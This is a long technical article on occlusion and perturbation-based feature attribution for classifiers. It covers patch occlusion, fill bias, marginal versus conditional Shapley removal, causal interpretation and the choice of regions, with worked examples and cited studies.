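# Occlusion and perturbation attribution: when removing part of an input is a valid test and when it misleads

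## How covering part of an image scores its importance

Occlusion is a way to find out which parts of an input a machine-learning model depends on. A researcher hides one part, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Occlusion is a type of perturbation, which is any deliberate change to an input made to see how the output responds. In occlusion, the change is to replace a whole region to simulate its absence. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, though people also apply occlusion to tables, brain scans and sound. Researchers don't need access to the model's internals, but they must be able to run it many times.

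An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, and returns a probability for every class it covers, with the probabilities adding up to one. We write x for the image and f(x) for the probability of one chosen class, such as "dog". A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and a typical network puts them through many layers of arithmetic, from which nobody can read off which pixels mattered.

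An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a coloured map over the picture. The map is a claim about how the model behaves on that picture, not about the object in it. If a classifier relies on the lawn to recognise dogs, a correct map highlights the lawn. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, therefore distinguish two standards, either of which a map can meet without the other. A map is faithful if it matches what the model does and plausible if it matches what a person would have marked.

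### Sliding a patch over a picture

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced this method to test whether a network locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. One of their three examples shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The top label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view.

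Their map plots the probability itself, so the important places show up as low values. Later practice turned the idea into a procedure that gives one score per pixel:

1. Run the model on the untouched image and record the score, f(x).
2. Cover a square patch P with a fill, which is the name for whatever goes in place of the removed region.
3. Run the model on the altered image, x_P, and record f(x_P).
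4. Take the difference, f(x) − f(x_P).
5. Move the patch along by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeat until the patches have covered the whole image.
6. Give each pixel the average of the differences from all the patches that covered it.

Captum, a software library for attribution, implements the procedure in this form, averaging included.

In a hypothetical example, a 32×32-pixel patch moves across a 224×224 picture of a dog on grass with a stride of 16 pixels. The patch fits in (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions along each side, so the method needs 13×13 = 169 runs in addition to the original one. The model gives the original picture a probability of 0.90 for "dog". Covering the dog's head lowers the probability to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. Covering a patch of grass lowers it to 0.85, a drop of 0.05, so the head scores twelve times as high as the grass.

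Neighbouring patches overlap by half, so a pixel well inside the picture lies under four patches, one at the edge under two and one in the corner under one. If the four patches covering the dog's nose produce drops of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, the nose scores their average, 0.35, well below the largest single drop. Every other pixel in the same 16×16 block lies under the same four patches and gets the same score. The map therefore consists of 14×14 blocks, and any smoother appearance comes from the plotting software. A smaller stride gives a finer map but takes more reruns. Captum's default stride of 1 would take 193×193 = 37,249 for the same picture and patch.

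The difference is negative when covering something raises the score. Fleuret's course handout *Visualizing the processing in the input* shows drops in red and rises in blue. Covering the ball in the Pomeranian photograph might well produce blue, because the probabilities add up to one and any probability lost by "tennis ball" must go to other classes.

Rescaling a map can hide how large the differences were. *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs*, for example, rescales its occlusion values to run from 0 to 1. If each map is rescaled separately, a map whose largest drop was 0.60 and one whose largest drop was 0.001 look equally bright, and the reader can't tell whether covering anything made a difference.

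### Probability or log-odds

The common alternative to using a probability as the score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stays sensitive to changes in p near 0 or 1. A probability of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, and 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85, so covering the dog's head lowers the log-odds by about 3.04. Covering the grass lowers them by about 0.46. The drop for the head is still larger, but now by a factor of between six and seven.

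| Region covered | Before | After | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.04 |
| Grass | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| A region in a second picture | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

The last row shows that the choice of scale can change how regions rank. The region in the second picture matters less than the grass in the first on the probability scale, but five times as much as the grass on the log-odds scale. Both scores are correct. Covering the region lowered the probability by less than one percentage point, but it raised the combined probability of all the other classes tenfold, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

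The disagreement comes from softmax, the classifier's last step, which turns the network's unbounded class scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The log-odds of a class c equal z_c minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. If covering a patch lowers z_c by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the log-odds fall by exactly 2 whatever their starting value. The probability falls by 0.38 if it started at 0.5, but by only 0.006 if it started at 0.999, so when the classifier is very confident, every region can look unimportant if importance is measured by the drop in probability.

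Within one image, the two scales rank single patches identically, because all the differences start from the same f(x) and the log-odds rise whenever the probability rises. The order can change only when someone compares regions across images, as in the table, or averages overlapping patches. For example, if the original score is 0.999, one pixel might lie under two patches that each lower the score to 0.99, while another lies under one patch that lowers it to 0.98 and one that leaves it unchanged. The average drop is 0.009 in probability and 2.31 in log-odds for the first pixel, and 0.0095 and 1.51 for the second, so the second ranks higher by probability and the first by log-odds.

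Log-odds can also mislead, because they can give a large score to a change between two negligible probabilities. A fall in probability from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowers the log-odds by 2.30, nearly as much as a fall from 0.999 to 0.99, though hardly anyone would care about the first change. Log-odds are usually more informative for confident predictions, but probability is better for judging what a user of the system would notice.

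### Why removing a region means replacing it

A classifier with a fixed-size input needs a number at every pixel, and no number means "nothing here". Removing part of an image therefore means replacing its pixels with other values, and even a black square is something a camera could have photographed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) notes more generally that most models need all of their inputs to make a prediction, so an input can't simply be left out.

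A test can replace pixels with different values from the ones the researcher seems to have chosen. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes a test that adds slight random noise inside a 5×5 window and then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Earlier processing had centred each colour channel on its average, so darker-than-average pixels had negative values. Clipping raises most of those pixels to zero, the mean colour. Although the test adds noise, it works mainly by covering the dark pixels, so it amounts to a partial occlusion.

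Whether a substitution does harm depends on the model's training. Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, few of which can have had a flat grey square in the middle. A picture with such a square is off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model trained on. Training adjusts the network to give the right outputs on the training images, and no data constrained its output on a picture like this one. The softmax step still produces probabilities that add up to one, and they don't show that the input is unusual. The output may be sensible, but it may also change for reasons unrelated to the covered content. For example, predictions may drift towards "healthy" while a tumour is still in plain view. This systematic shift is known as missingness bias and is the subject of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026).

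A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Imagine a version of the classifier that could leave the patch out of account altogether, and write F for its score on the rest of the picture. Then

f(x) − f(x_P) = [f(x) − F] + [F − f(x_P)].

The first bracket is the effect of losing the content, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the effect of the fill. The experiment measures only their sum. If F were 0.50 for the picture without the dog's head, then 0.40 of the 0.60 drop would come from losing the head and 0.20 from the grey square. The 0.05 drop for the grass might come entirely from the square. A fill can also raise the score and hide a real loss. According to Sarpong and Commey, Hooker and colleagues raised the same objection to tests that delete the highest-scoring parts of an input and look for a drop, because the drop may reflect how unfamiliar the altered input is rather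 than how important the deleted parts were.

If the second bracket were the same for every patch, it would inflate all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The Pomeranian result is therefore some evidence that the face mattered, because the same grey square left the top label in place at most positions and changed it over the face, which a uniform effect can't explain. But the effect may not be uniform. A grey square barely changes the pixels on a grey road, while on a white dog it creates four sharp edges and a large block of foreign colour. The fill effect can vary with the same content the researcher is trying to score.

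F has to be chosen rather than measured, because f accepts only complete images and somebody must decide what its value on an incomplete one should mean. Covert and colleagues require such an extension to ignore the removed values and to agree with f when nothing is missing. Filling with black and filling with grey both meet these conditions, though they can give different scores. If a researcher defined absence as grey, the second bracket would vanish by definition, but the map would then show how the model responds to grey squares, which is seldom what anyone wants to know.

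### Three choices behind every map

Covert and colleagues found that 26 explanation methods all work by removing parts of the input, and that three choices fully specify each method.

- How the method removes a part. The fill may be a constant or a blur, generated content, or values drawn from other data, either with regard to what remains visible (a conditional fill) or without it (a marginal fill).
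- Which output it watches. This may be the probability of one class or its log-odds, the model's error on one example or on a whole dataset, or the activity of a unit inside the network.
- How it summarises the results. Sliding-patch occlusion removes one region at a time and reports the difference, while methods such as LIME, RISE and Shapley values combine runs with many regions missing at once.

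Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and the three researchers built and compared more than 60 new combinations. Considering each choice separately also helps the reader find the cause when two maps disagree.

Zeiler and Fergus give an example without using these terms. For each grey square, they recorded both the class probability and the total activity of one feature map, a grid of units in the network's fifth layer that respond to a particular visual pattern. For a picture of a car, the feature map responded most strongly to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Both results came from the same picture, square and network, and only the measured output differed.

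The second choice also involves deciding which class to track. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability of the correct class, while many later users track the class that the model predicted. These are the same class when the model is right. When it is wrong, a map for the predicted class is about the source of the error, while a map for the correct class is about any remaining support for the right answer.

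### Current use in medicine

The 2013 procedure is still in regular use, especially in medical imaging. In *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, Sravani and Koppu (2026) apply it to an ensemble of three networks that sorts skin lesions into seven types. They slide a 28-pixel grey patch over 224×224 images with a stride of 14, rerunning the ensemble 15×15 = 225 times per image, and record the drop in the probability of the predicted class. Their training included random erasing, which overwrites a random rectangle in a fraction of the training images. An image with a covered patch is therefore closer to these networks' training data than it would be for most networks, although the erasing was meant to make them robust to hair, air bubbles and ruler marks.

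Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026) apply the method to three-dimensional brain scans in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*. They set a cube of 3×3×3 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) to zero, move it through the scan without overlap, and average the maps of 100 people. Each voxel is 2 mm wide and the values run from 0 to 1, so the fill is a black cube 6 mm across. Fluid is dark on this type of scan, and fluid in place of tissue is a sign that the brain has shrunk. A black cube could therefore add evidence of disease while removing tissue. Averaging over 100 people would not cancel that effect if it occurred in all of them.

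In *Automated Classification of Endometrial Pathologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, Bais, Kokkas and colleagues (2026) divide 384×384 images from inside the uterus into non-overlapping 32×32 patches and cover each patch in turn with the image's mean colour, which takes 144 reruns of the model per image. Their map is brightest over the visible fibroid, a benign growth, and they take this as support for the model's clinical credibility. The support is thin because the map comes from a single image that the model classified correctly, and the model recognised only 16 of the 34 fibroids in the validation set. The map also shows weaker responses around the rim of the field of view, which Bais and colleagues attribute to the geometry of the recording. They may be right that the rim is part of the visual context, but a flat, mean-coloured square there could also lower the score simply because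 the training images had no such squares at the rim. One map made with one fill isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

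## Deciding what question the removal should answer

How a researcher should define a classifier's score on an incomplete picture depends on what the researcher wants to find out. People use attribution maps to answer three different questions:

- How does the function respond to this substitution?
- What evidence does the model use on real data?
- What causes the outcome in the world?

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues moved a black cube through brain scans, the change in score showed exactly how their model responds to black cubes. It was weaker evidence about which tissue the model uses in ordinary scans, which don't contain black cubes, and hardly any evidence about whether damage to that tissue causes dementia.

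### Two ways to average over the missing part

Instead of choosing one fixed fill, a researcher can try many fills and average the results. Let S be the set of parts that stay, x_S their values in the input under test, and X_rest the removed parts, which now vary at random. E stands for the average. The marginal expectation is

E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and the conditional expectation is

E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S].

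The first averages over marginal fills, which are copied from randomly chosen items in the dataset. The second averages over conditional fills, which are copied only from items that match the tested input on the parts that are not removed.

If the head is removed from a photograph of a dog, a marginal fill might replace it with sky, brickwork or part of a bus, while a conditional fill would nearly always replace it with another dog's head. The probability of "dog" might therefore fall a lot with the marginal fill and hardly at all with the conditional one. Neither result is wrong, because the marginal one shows that the output depends on those pixels, while the conditional one shows that the head adds little information to the rest of the picture.

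The two averages agree when the removed parts are statistically independent of the parts that stay, which is almost never true of neighbouring regions in a photograph. Many researchers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. Some researchers reserve "interventional" for an intervention on the features in the real world, which requires more information.

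### Why setting an input is always allowed

The main argument for marginal removal comes from the study of causes, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to mark this difference. The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, which cuts X off from whatever normally determines it.

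Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply the operator to the model itself. They separate the true features of an object from the numbers that a program receives, and treat only the numbers as causes of the output. Inside the computer, no input determines any other. Overwriting one pixel leaves all the others as they were, so the parts that nobody sets keep their usual joint distribution, and

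E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. To use this result, a researcher doesn't need to know how the features affect one another in the world. The program accepts any array of the right size, so setting an input is always a valid intervention on the model as a computation, even if the result is a dog with a bus for a head.

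However, the result describes how f behaves at the altered input. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model whose inputs include a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Marginal sampling may combine an age below 16 with a licence. The model will return a number for this impossible person, but the input is off-distribution, so the number may have little to do with how the model handles real people.

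Rozenfeld nevertheless prefers marginal removal. On this view, such cases are a practical problem, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, that people can often at least partly fix. That may be reasonable for a table with a few impossible rows, but it is less reassuring for images, where nearly every picture spliced from two photographs is unlike anything in the training set.

### A score for a feature the model ignores

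Janzing and colleagues also have an example in which conditional removal goes wrong, or seems to. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2 completely. Both features are 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal: half the cases are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1). Take the input (1, 1), for which the model's output is 1. The two definitions give the following averages:

| Features that stay | Conditional average | Marginal average |
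|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. If x2 = 1 stays and x1 is missing, the conditional fill has to be x1 = 1, because the two features are always equal. The marginal fill is 0 half the time.

Janzing and colleagues turn these averages into scores with the Shapley value, which averages the change from restoring a feature over every order in which the features could be restored, here two. With conditional fills, restoring x2 first raises the average from 1/2 to 1, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its score is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4. The same arithmetic gives x1 a score of 1/4. With marginal fills, restoring x2 changes nothing in either order, so x2 scores 0 and x1 scores 1/2. In both cases the scores add up to 1/2, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/2.

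So conditional removal gives half the credit to a feature that the function never uses. Janzing and colleagues conclude from this that removal should be marginal. They add that SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, already used marginal fills, but only as an approximation to the conditional ones its designers intended. They wanted to stop people from making that approximation more accurate, which they thought would make the package worse.

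Ordinary occlusion, which removes one part at a time from the complete input, gives different results in this example. With conditional fills, removing x1 lowers the score by 1 − 1 = 0, because x2 reveals x1's value. Removing x2 also lowers it by 0. Conditional occlusion therefore credits neither feature, even though the model uses x1. Marginal occlusion gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. With conditional fills, the dog's head could likewise score near zero, even if the classifier responded to nothing else.

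The problem isn't limited to features that are exact copies. Rozenfeld works out the conditional Shapley values for a linear model, β0 + β1x1 + β2x2, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The score of x1 is

β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2).

If β1 = 0, the model does not use x1, but x1 still gets a score of ρβ2x1/2, which is proportional to its correlation with x2.

Rozenfeld also shows that, for two features, these scores equal the average of two sets of causal scores, one assuming that x1 affects x2 and the other assuming that x2 affects x1. He concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation and is unsound. This is a good objection to reading conditional scores as causal effects, but not to reading them as a measure of how informative each feature is, since correlated features carry information about each other.

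### Models that agree on all real data

The case for conditional removal starts with the impossible inputs that marginal removal creates. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) keep some pixels of a handwritten digit and fill in the others from randomly chosen digits, as marginal removal requires. The results hardly look like digits. Frye and colleagues argue that a network's output on such images is uncontrolled, and that an explanation that averages over it has the same problem.

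They also point out that two models can give the same output on every real input and still receive different marginal explanations. If the features obey some constraint, such as x1 − x2 = 0, adding a multiple of the left-hand side to the model doesn't change its predictions on real inputs. In the data from Janzing's example, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, and the three functions below agree on both.

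| Function | Marginal scores of x1 and x2 at (1, 1) | Conditional scores of x1 and x2 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x2 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 2x1 − x2 | 1 and −1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The marginal scores follow the formula as written. The conditional scores depend only on the outputs for real data, so they are the same for all three. More generally, a model may behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, so a test that uses perturbed inputs can miss something the model depends on.

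The difference between these functions matters only if the constraint may stop holding. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers in the same room. While both work, the functions give the same output, and it would be odd to say that only one thermometer matters. If the first thermometer breaks, the function x1 fails but the function x2 still works. An engineer who wants to know what would happen in that case should use marginal scores, because a broken thermometer can produce the mismatched readings that the constraint had ruled out.

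Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, detected these odd points with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an odd point should score its first five features highest. With marginal fills, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. The error rate was far lower with conditional fills.

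The cause was the splicing. Combining some features from a point near 0 with others from a point near 1 produces an outlier, so the fill creates what the explanation is supposed to account for. The forest does flag those combinations, and the marginal scores describe the function accurately. But someone who asks why this point was flagged wants to know what sets it apart from the other points in the data, and the marginal scores often got that wrong.

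Correlated measurements also cause problems in real data. Frye and colleagues trained a network to tell younger abalone from older ones using physical characteristics, including four weights and three lengths that are tightly correlated. They averaged each feature's scores over the dataset, which should give its share of the model's accuracy. With marginal fills, one feature got a large negative share, as if the model would do better without it. In a simpler synthetic example, they traced negative shares to overweighting feature combinations that are rare in the data.

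### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional scores are right in general. Marginal scores are true to the model because they can credit only features that the function uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they spread credit over all the features that carry the same information.

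This spreading can reach even a feature the model doesn't use. For their first dataset, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether people in a US health survey would die within five years. The model had no access to body mass index, but when they included the index among the features to explain, it got a nonzero conditional score and the other features' scores shrank. They see a use for this, since a conditional score can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers left out.

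An experiment designed to show when marginal scores are better used a model trained to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the marginal score of a feature in a linear model is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's average, and the output falls by exactly this amount when the feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal scores predict the effect of marginal substitutions, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature and leave the others alone.

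Their example for conditional scores uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory doesn't care which member of a correlated group the lasso picked.

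When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features, marginal scores could reflect that spread. Some of the advantage of conditional removal with the lasso therefore came from correcting for an arbitrary choice in the training method.

Frye and colleagues explain more precisely what "true to the data" means. If f gives the true probability of each class y for a complete input, then its conditional expectation given x_S is p(y | x_S), the best prediction anyone could make from x_S alone. They checked this on a drug-use survey by training a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then training a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched the conditional scores of the original forest. With an accurate model, conditional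 scores measure how useful each feature would be for prediction, and a different accurate model would get much the same scores.

Conditional removal is useful for studying data but less so for telling models apart. On real data, it can show which information the model's predictions reflect. But if two parts of the input always carry the same information, no test restricted to real data, including this one, can show which of them the model uses.

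### What each choice costs

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the decision a "catch-22". Marginal removal makes the explanation depend on how the model extrapolates. They imagine a dataset with two independent features, X1 and X2, and a third, X3 = X1·X2. If x1 and x2 stay and X3 comes from another row, X3 will almost certainly not equal their product. The training data contains no such mismatch, but the model's response to it still goes into the score.

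Conditional removal requires an estimate of what the missing parts are likely to be. An exact Shapley calculation with d features needs 2^d distributions, one for each set of features that might stay. Occlusion with a patch that slides over 169 positions needs only 169. But estimating each of those distributions over possible image content in practice requires a generative model, which has errors of its own.

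A simple way to estimate the conditional average is to average the model's output over items in the dataset that match the features being kept, but this is unreliable when matches are rare. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. In the extreme case, every value in a row is unique to that row, so the row's only match is itself, whichever feature is kept. The conditional average then always equals the model's output on that row, and every feature gets the same score. Photographs are close to this extreme, because no two have identical pixels outside a given patch.

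Conditional scores also depend on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. For example, let A and B be independent coin flips, and let the output be 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input A = B = 1, both features have a conditional Shapley value of 3/8. With C on the list, A gets 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions are the same, but A's score, which used to equal B's, is now two and a half times as large. B and C together get less than B had before. Two auditors of the same model could reach different conclusions because only one listed the copy.

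Conditional removal doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated features have equal effects, switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't make their order reliable. This fits the table of three functions above, where the conditional scores tie and any small error would decide which feature comes first. The paper also reports an experiment with the SHAP package in which the two features' coefficients differed by 0.10. The order flipped in 48% of cases under the package's marginal setting and in 34% under its "interventional" setting. The paper notes that the "interventional" setting doesn't exactly implement the theoretical conditional version, so these numbers are weaker evidence than the theorem.

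### Leaving out the unrealistic combinations

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise that they call ManifoldShap. They start with marginal substitution and then discard the combinations that fall outside a region Z, which is meant to contain the realistic inputs. The model's score on an incomplete input becomes

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

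Computing it is fairly simple. The researcher trains a second classifier to recognise inputs inside Z, generates marginal fills as usual, and averages the model's output over the combinations that this classifier places inside Z. Z can be the set of inputs whose probability density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest set containing, say, 99.9% of the data.

The size of Z controls a trade-off. If Z is very large, it allows almost every combination, and the result approaches the marginal one. If Z is small, the model's behaviour on strange inputs can't affect the result, but the scores are less faithful to the pure effect of setting an input. In Janzing's example, if Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), keeping x2 = 1 eliminates every fill except x1 = 1, and the unused feature again receives a score of 1/4. So the compromise helps when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, and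 makes no difference when one determines the other.

Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and the function f = x1. Marginal scores ranked x1 first for all 500 test points. ManifoldShap ranked x2 first for 4% of them, and conditional scores for more than 30%. They then used a function that equals x1 on the region containing 99.9% of the data but differs outside it. Marginal scores ranked x2 first for more than half the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. ManifoldShap was therefore slightly worse than marginal removal when the function was x1 everywhere and much better when the function differed outside that region, which supports the claim that it is a compromise.

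In a related approach, *RelShap* (2026) keeps the researcher's chosen distribution for the fills but allows only combinations that satisfy explicit, known relations between the features. The rule X3 = X1·X2, for instance, would exclude the wrong products in Kumar's example. This suits tables, where people often know such rules. Nobody can write down the rules that make an array of pixels a plausible photograph, so for images Z has to come from a learned model.

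### From the model to the world

None of these methods shows by itself what causes the outcome. Janzing and colleagues state explicitly that their causal argument covers only the program. In the world, the predicted outcome may well cause the features, as when a disease changes how a scan looks.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when an effect in the model does reveal a cause in the world. For a feature X_i that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define the effect on one input as

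P(y | X_i = 1, x′) − P(y | X_i = 0, x′),

where the model supplies both probabilities and x′ stands for the other features, which stay fixed. This is the difference that occlusion measures, with 0 as the fill. They then average it over the dataset. Their theorem says that the average is nonzero exactly when X_i is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

- The statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure that produced them.
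- The model gives the probability of the outcome precisely for every input.
- The inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.

These conditions are strong. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, so if a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, changing the sales figure changes its prediction, even though banning ice cream wouldn't prevent drownings. The third condition fails in this case. Cheng and colleagues show that a weaker causal interpretation is still possible if every missing cause has a direct cause or a direct effect among the inputs, but some features may then look like causes when they aren't. If a missing cause has neither among the inputs, they advise against any causal interpretation.

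The second condition also rules out Janzing's example. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the data contain no information about the outcome when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so a model couldn't learn the right probability from any amount of training.

Medical scans usually fail the fourth condition. Dementia shrinks brain tissue and the shrinkage changes the voxels, so the inputs are effects of the outcome. A map of a dementia classifier may be useful for checking the classifier, but the theorem doesn't justify reading it as a map of causes. Photographs can meet the condition if, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, the class label is treated as something that a labelling process produces from the image. The image features then come before the label. If the other conditions also hold, a feature with a nonzero effect is a cause of the label "dog", though not of there being a dog in the photograph.

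With a causal graph of the features, a third kind of removal is possible besides marginal and conditional removal. It uses the graph to work out how setting one feature in the world would change the others. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) compares all three on an imitation of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and assumes that age, sex and race affect the other inputs but not the reverse. Race got a higher score with the causal method than with marginal removal, because marginal removal can detect only direct effects on the output. The causal result depends on whether the assumed graph is correct. Even with a graph, explaining a prediction is different from measuring an effect in a population, a distinction that *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) draws for its own method.

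### What to report

Watson concludes that each kind of removal is "the right answer to a different question", and recent work mostly agrees. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal removal by default, examines the effect of conditional removal separately, and notes that switching changes the question. For tables, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal scores by default and discussing conditional scores where the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another. Their ten-item checklist for published studies includes the fill or the distribution it came from, the definition of absence, and any known failures that could apply. They also give examples of claims that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions, such as that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

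Reporting scores from both marginal and conditional fills is often the most informative option. If the scores agree, the choice of removal method made little difference. If a region scores high with marginal fills and near zero with conditional ones, either the rest of the image carries the same information or the model is reacting to unusual combinations of fill and surroundings. The researcher can then check which explanation holds.

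The choice of removal can also affect the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of absence in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. No definition reliably made their decisions more accurate. Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, while the 11% rise for marginal ones was within the margin of error. The cases used tabular data, and readers of image maps may react differently. Still, the finding is a reason not to choose a kind of removal because its explanations seem more convincing.

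| Question | Removal that answers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How does the function respond to this substitution? | The fill in question, or marginal fills for an average over many substitutions | Only the model and the fills |
| What evidence does the model use on real data? | Conditional fills, or marginal fills without the unrealistic combinations | A good estimate of which inputs are realistic; can't separate parts that carry the same information |
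| What causes the outcome in the world? | No fill alone; an intervention on the real features, by experiment or through a causal graph | Causal knowledge from outside the model |

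## Choosing the regions and how many to remove at once

Before choosing a fill, a researcher has to divide the image into regions and decide how many to cover in each test. A feature the model relies on can score zero if the regions are too small to hide it or if the image contains the same evidence twice.

### Patch size and stride

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran sliding-patch occlusion on 224×224 photographs with a 64×64 patch and a stride of 8. This takes 21×21 = 441 reruns, each with about 8% of the picture covered. The map has a new value every eight pixels, but the patch size limits the detail it can resolve. Suppose the model depends on a single pixel, and its score falls by the same amount whenever a patch covers that pixel. A pixel 32 places to the side shares half its patches with that one, so it gets half the value on the map. The single pixel therefore appears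 as a blob about 64 pixels wide at half its peak value, more than a quarter of the picture's width. A smaller stride makes the blob smoother but doesn't make it narrower.

Large regions also merge features. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) tested several patch sizes on simulated signals for fault diagnosis. Small and medium patches separated the component that indicated the fault from one that didn't, but the largest patches made their contributions indistinguishable. The position of the boundaries matters too. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a picture whose decisive content lies in the middle. Dividing it into quadrants makes all four equally important, so the scores don't show where that content is.

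Very small regions make poor tests because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can usually use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred area. Covering the pixels of a dog's nose one at a time could therefore barely lower the class score for any pixel, even if covering the whole nose would change the prediction. A sensible patch is about as large as the features the researcher wants to tell apart. That size is seldom known in advance, so it helps to compare maps made with several patch sizes.

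### Superpixels and the outlines they leave

A superpixel is a group of neighbouring, similar pixels that the researcher treats as one region. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes SLIC, a common algorithm for forming superpixels. SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre closest to it in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the regions stop changing. The regions tend to follow the edges of objects, so the attribution map can highlight an ear or a wheel that a square patch would mix with background.

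Grouping pixels by colour works only if similar colours belong together. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that superpixels divide an image badly when something partly hides the object or when the image is noisy. Noise makes the regions very unequal in size, which changes the areas that the explanation marks as relevant. LIMEcraft therefore lets people draw regions by hand. The choice of superpixel algorithm matters even on clean images. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) replaced LIME's default algorithm with others, and the explanations of a malaria classifier changed.

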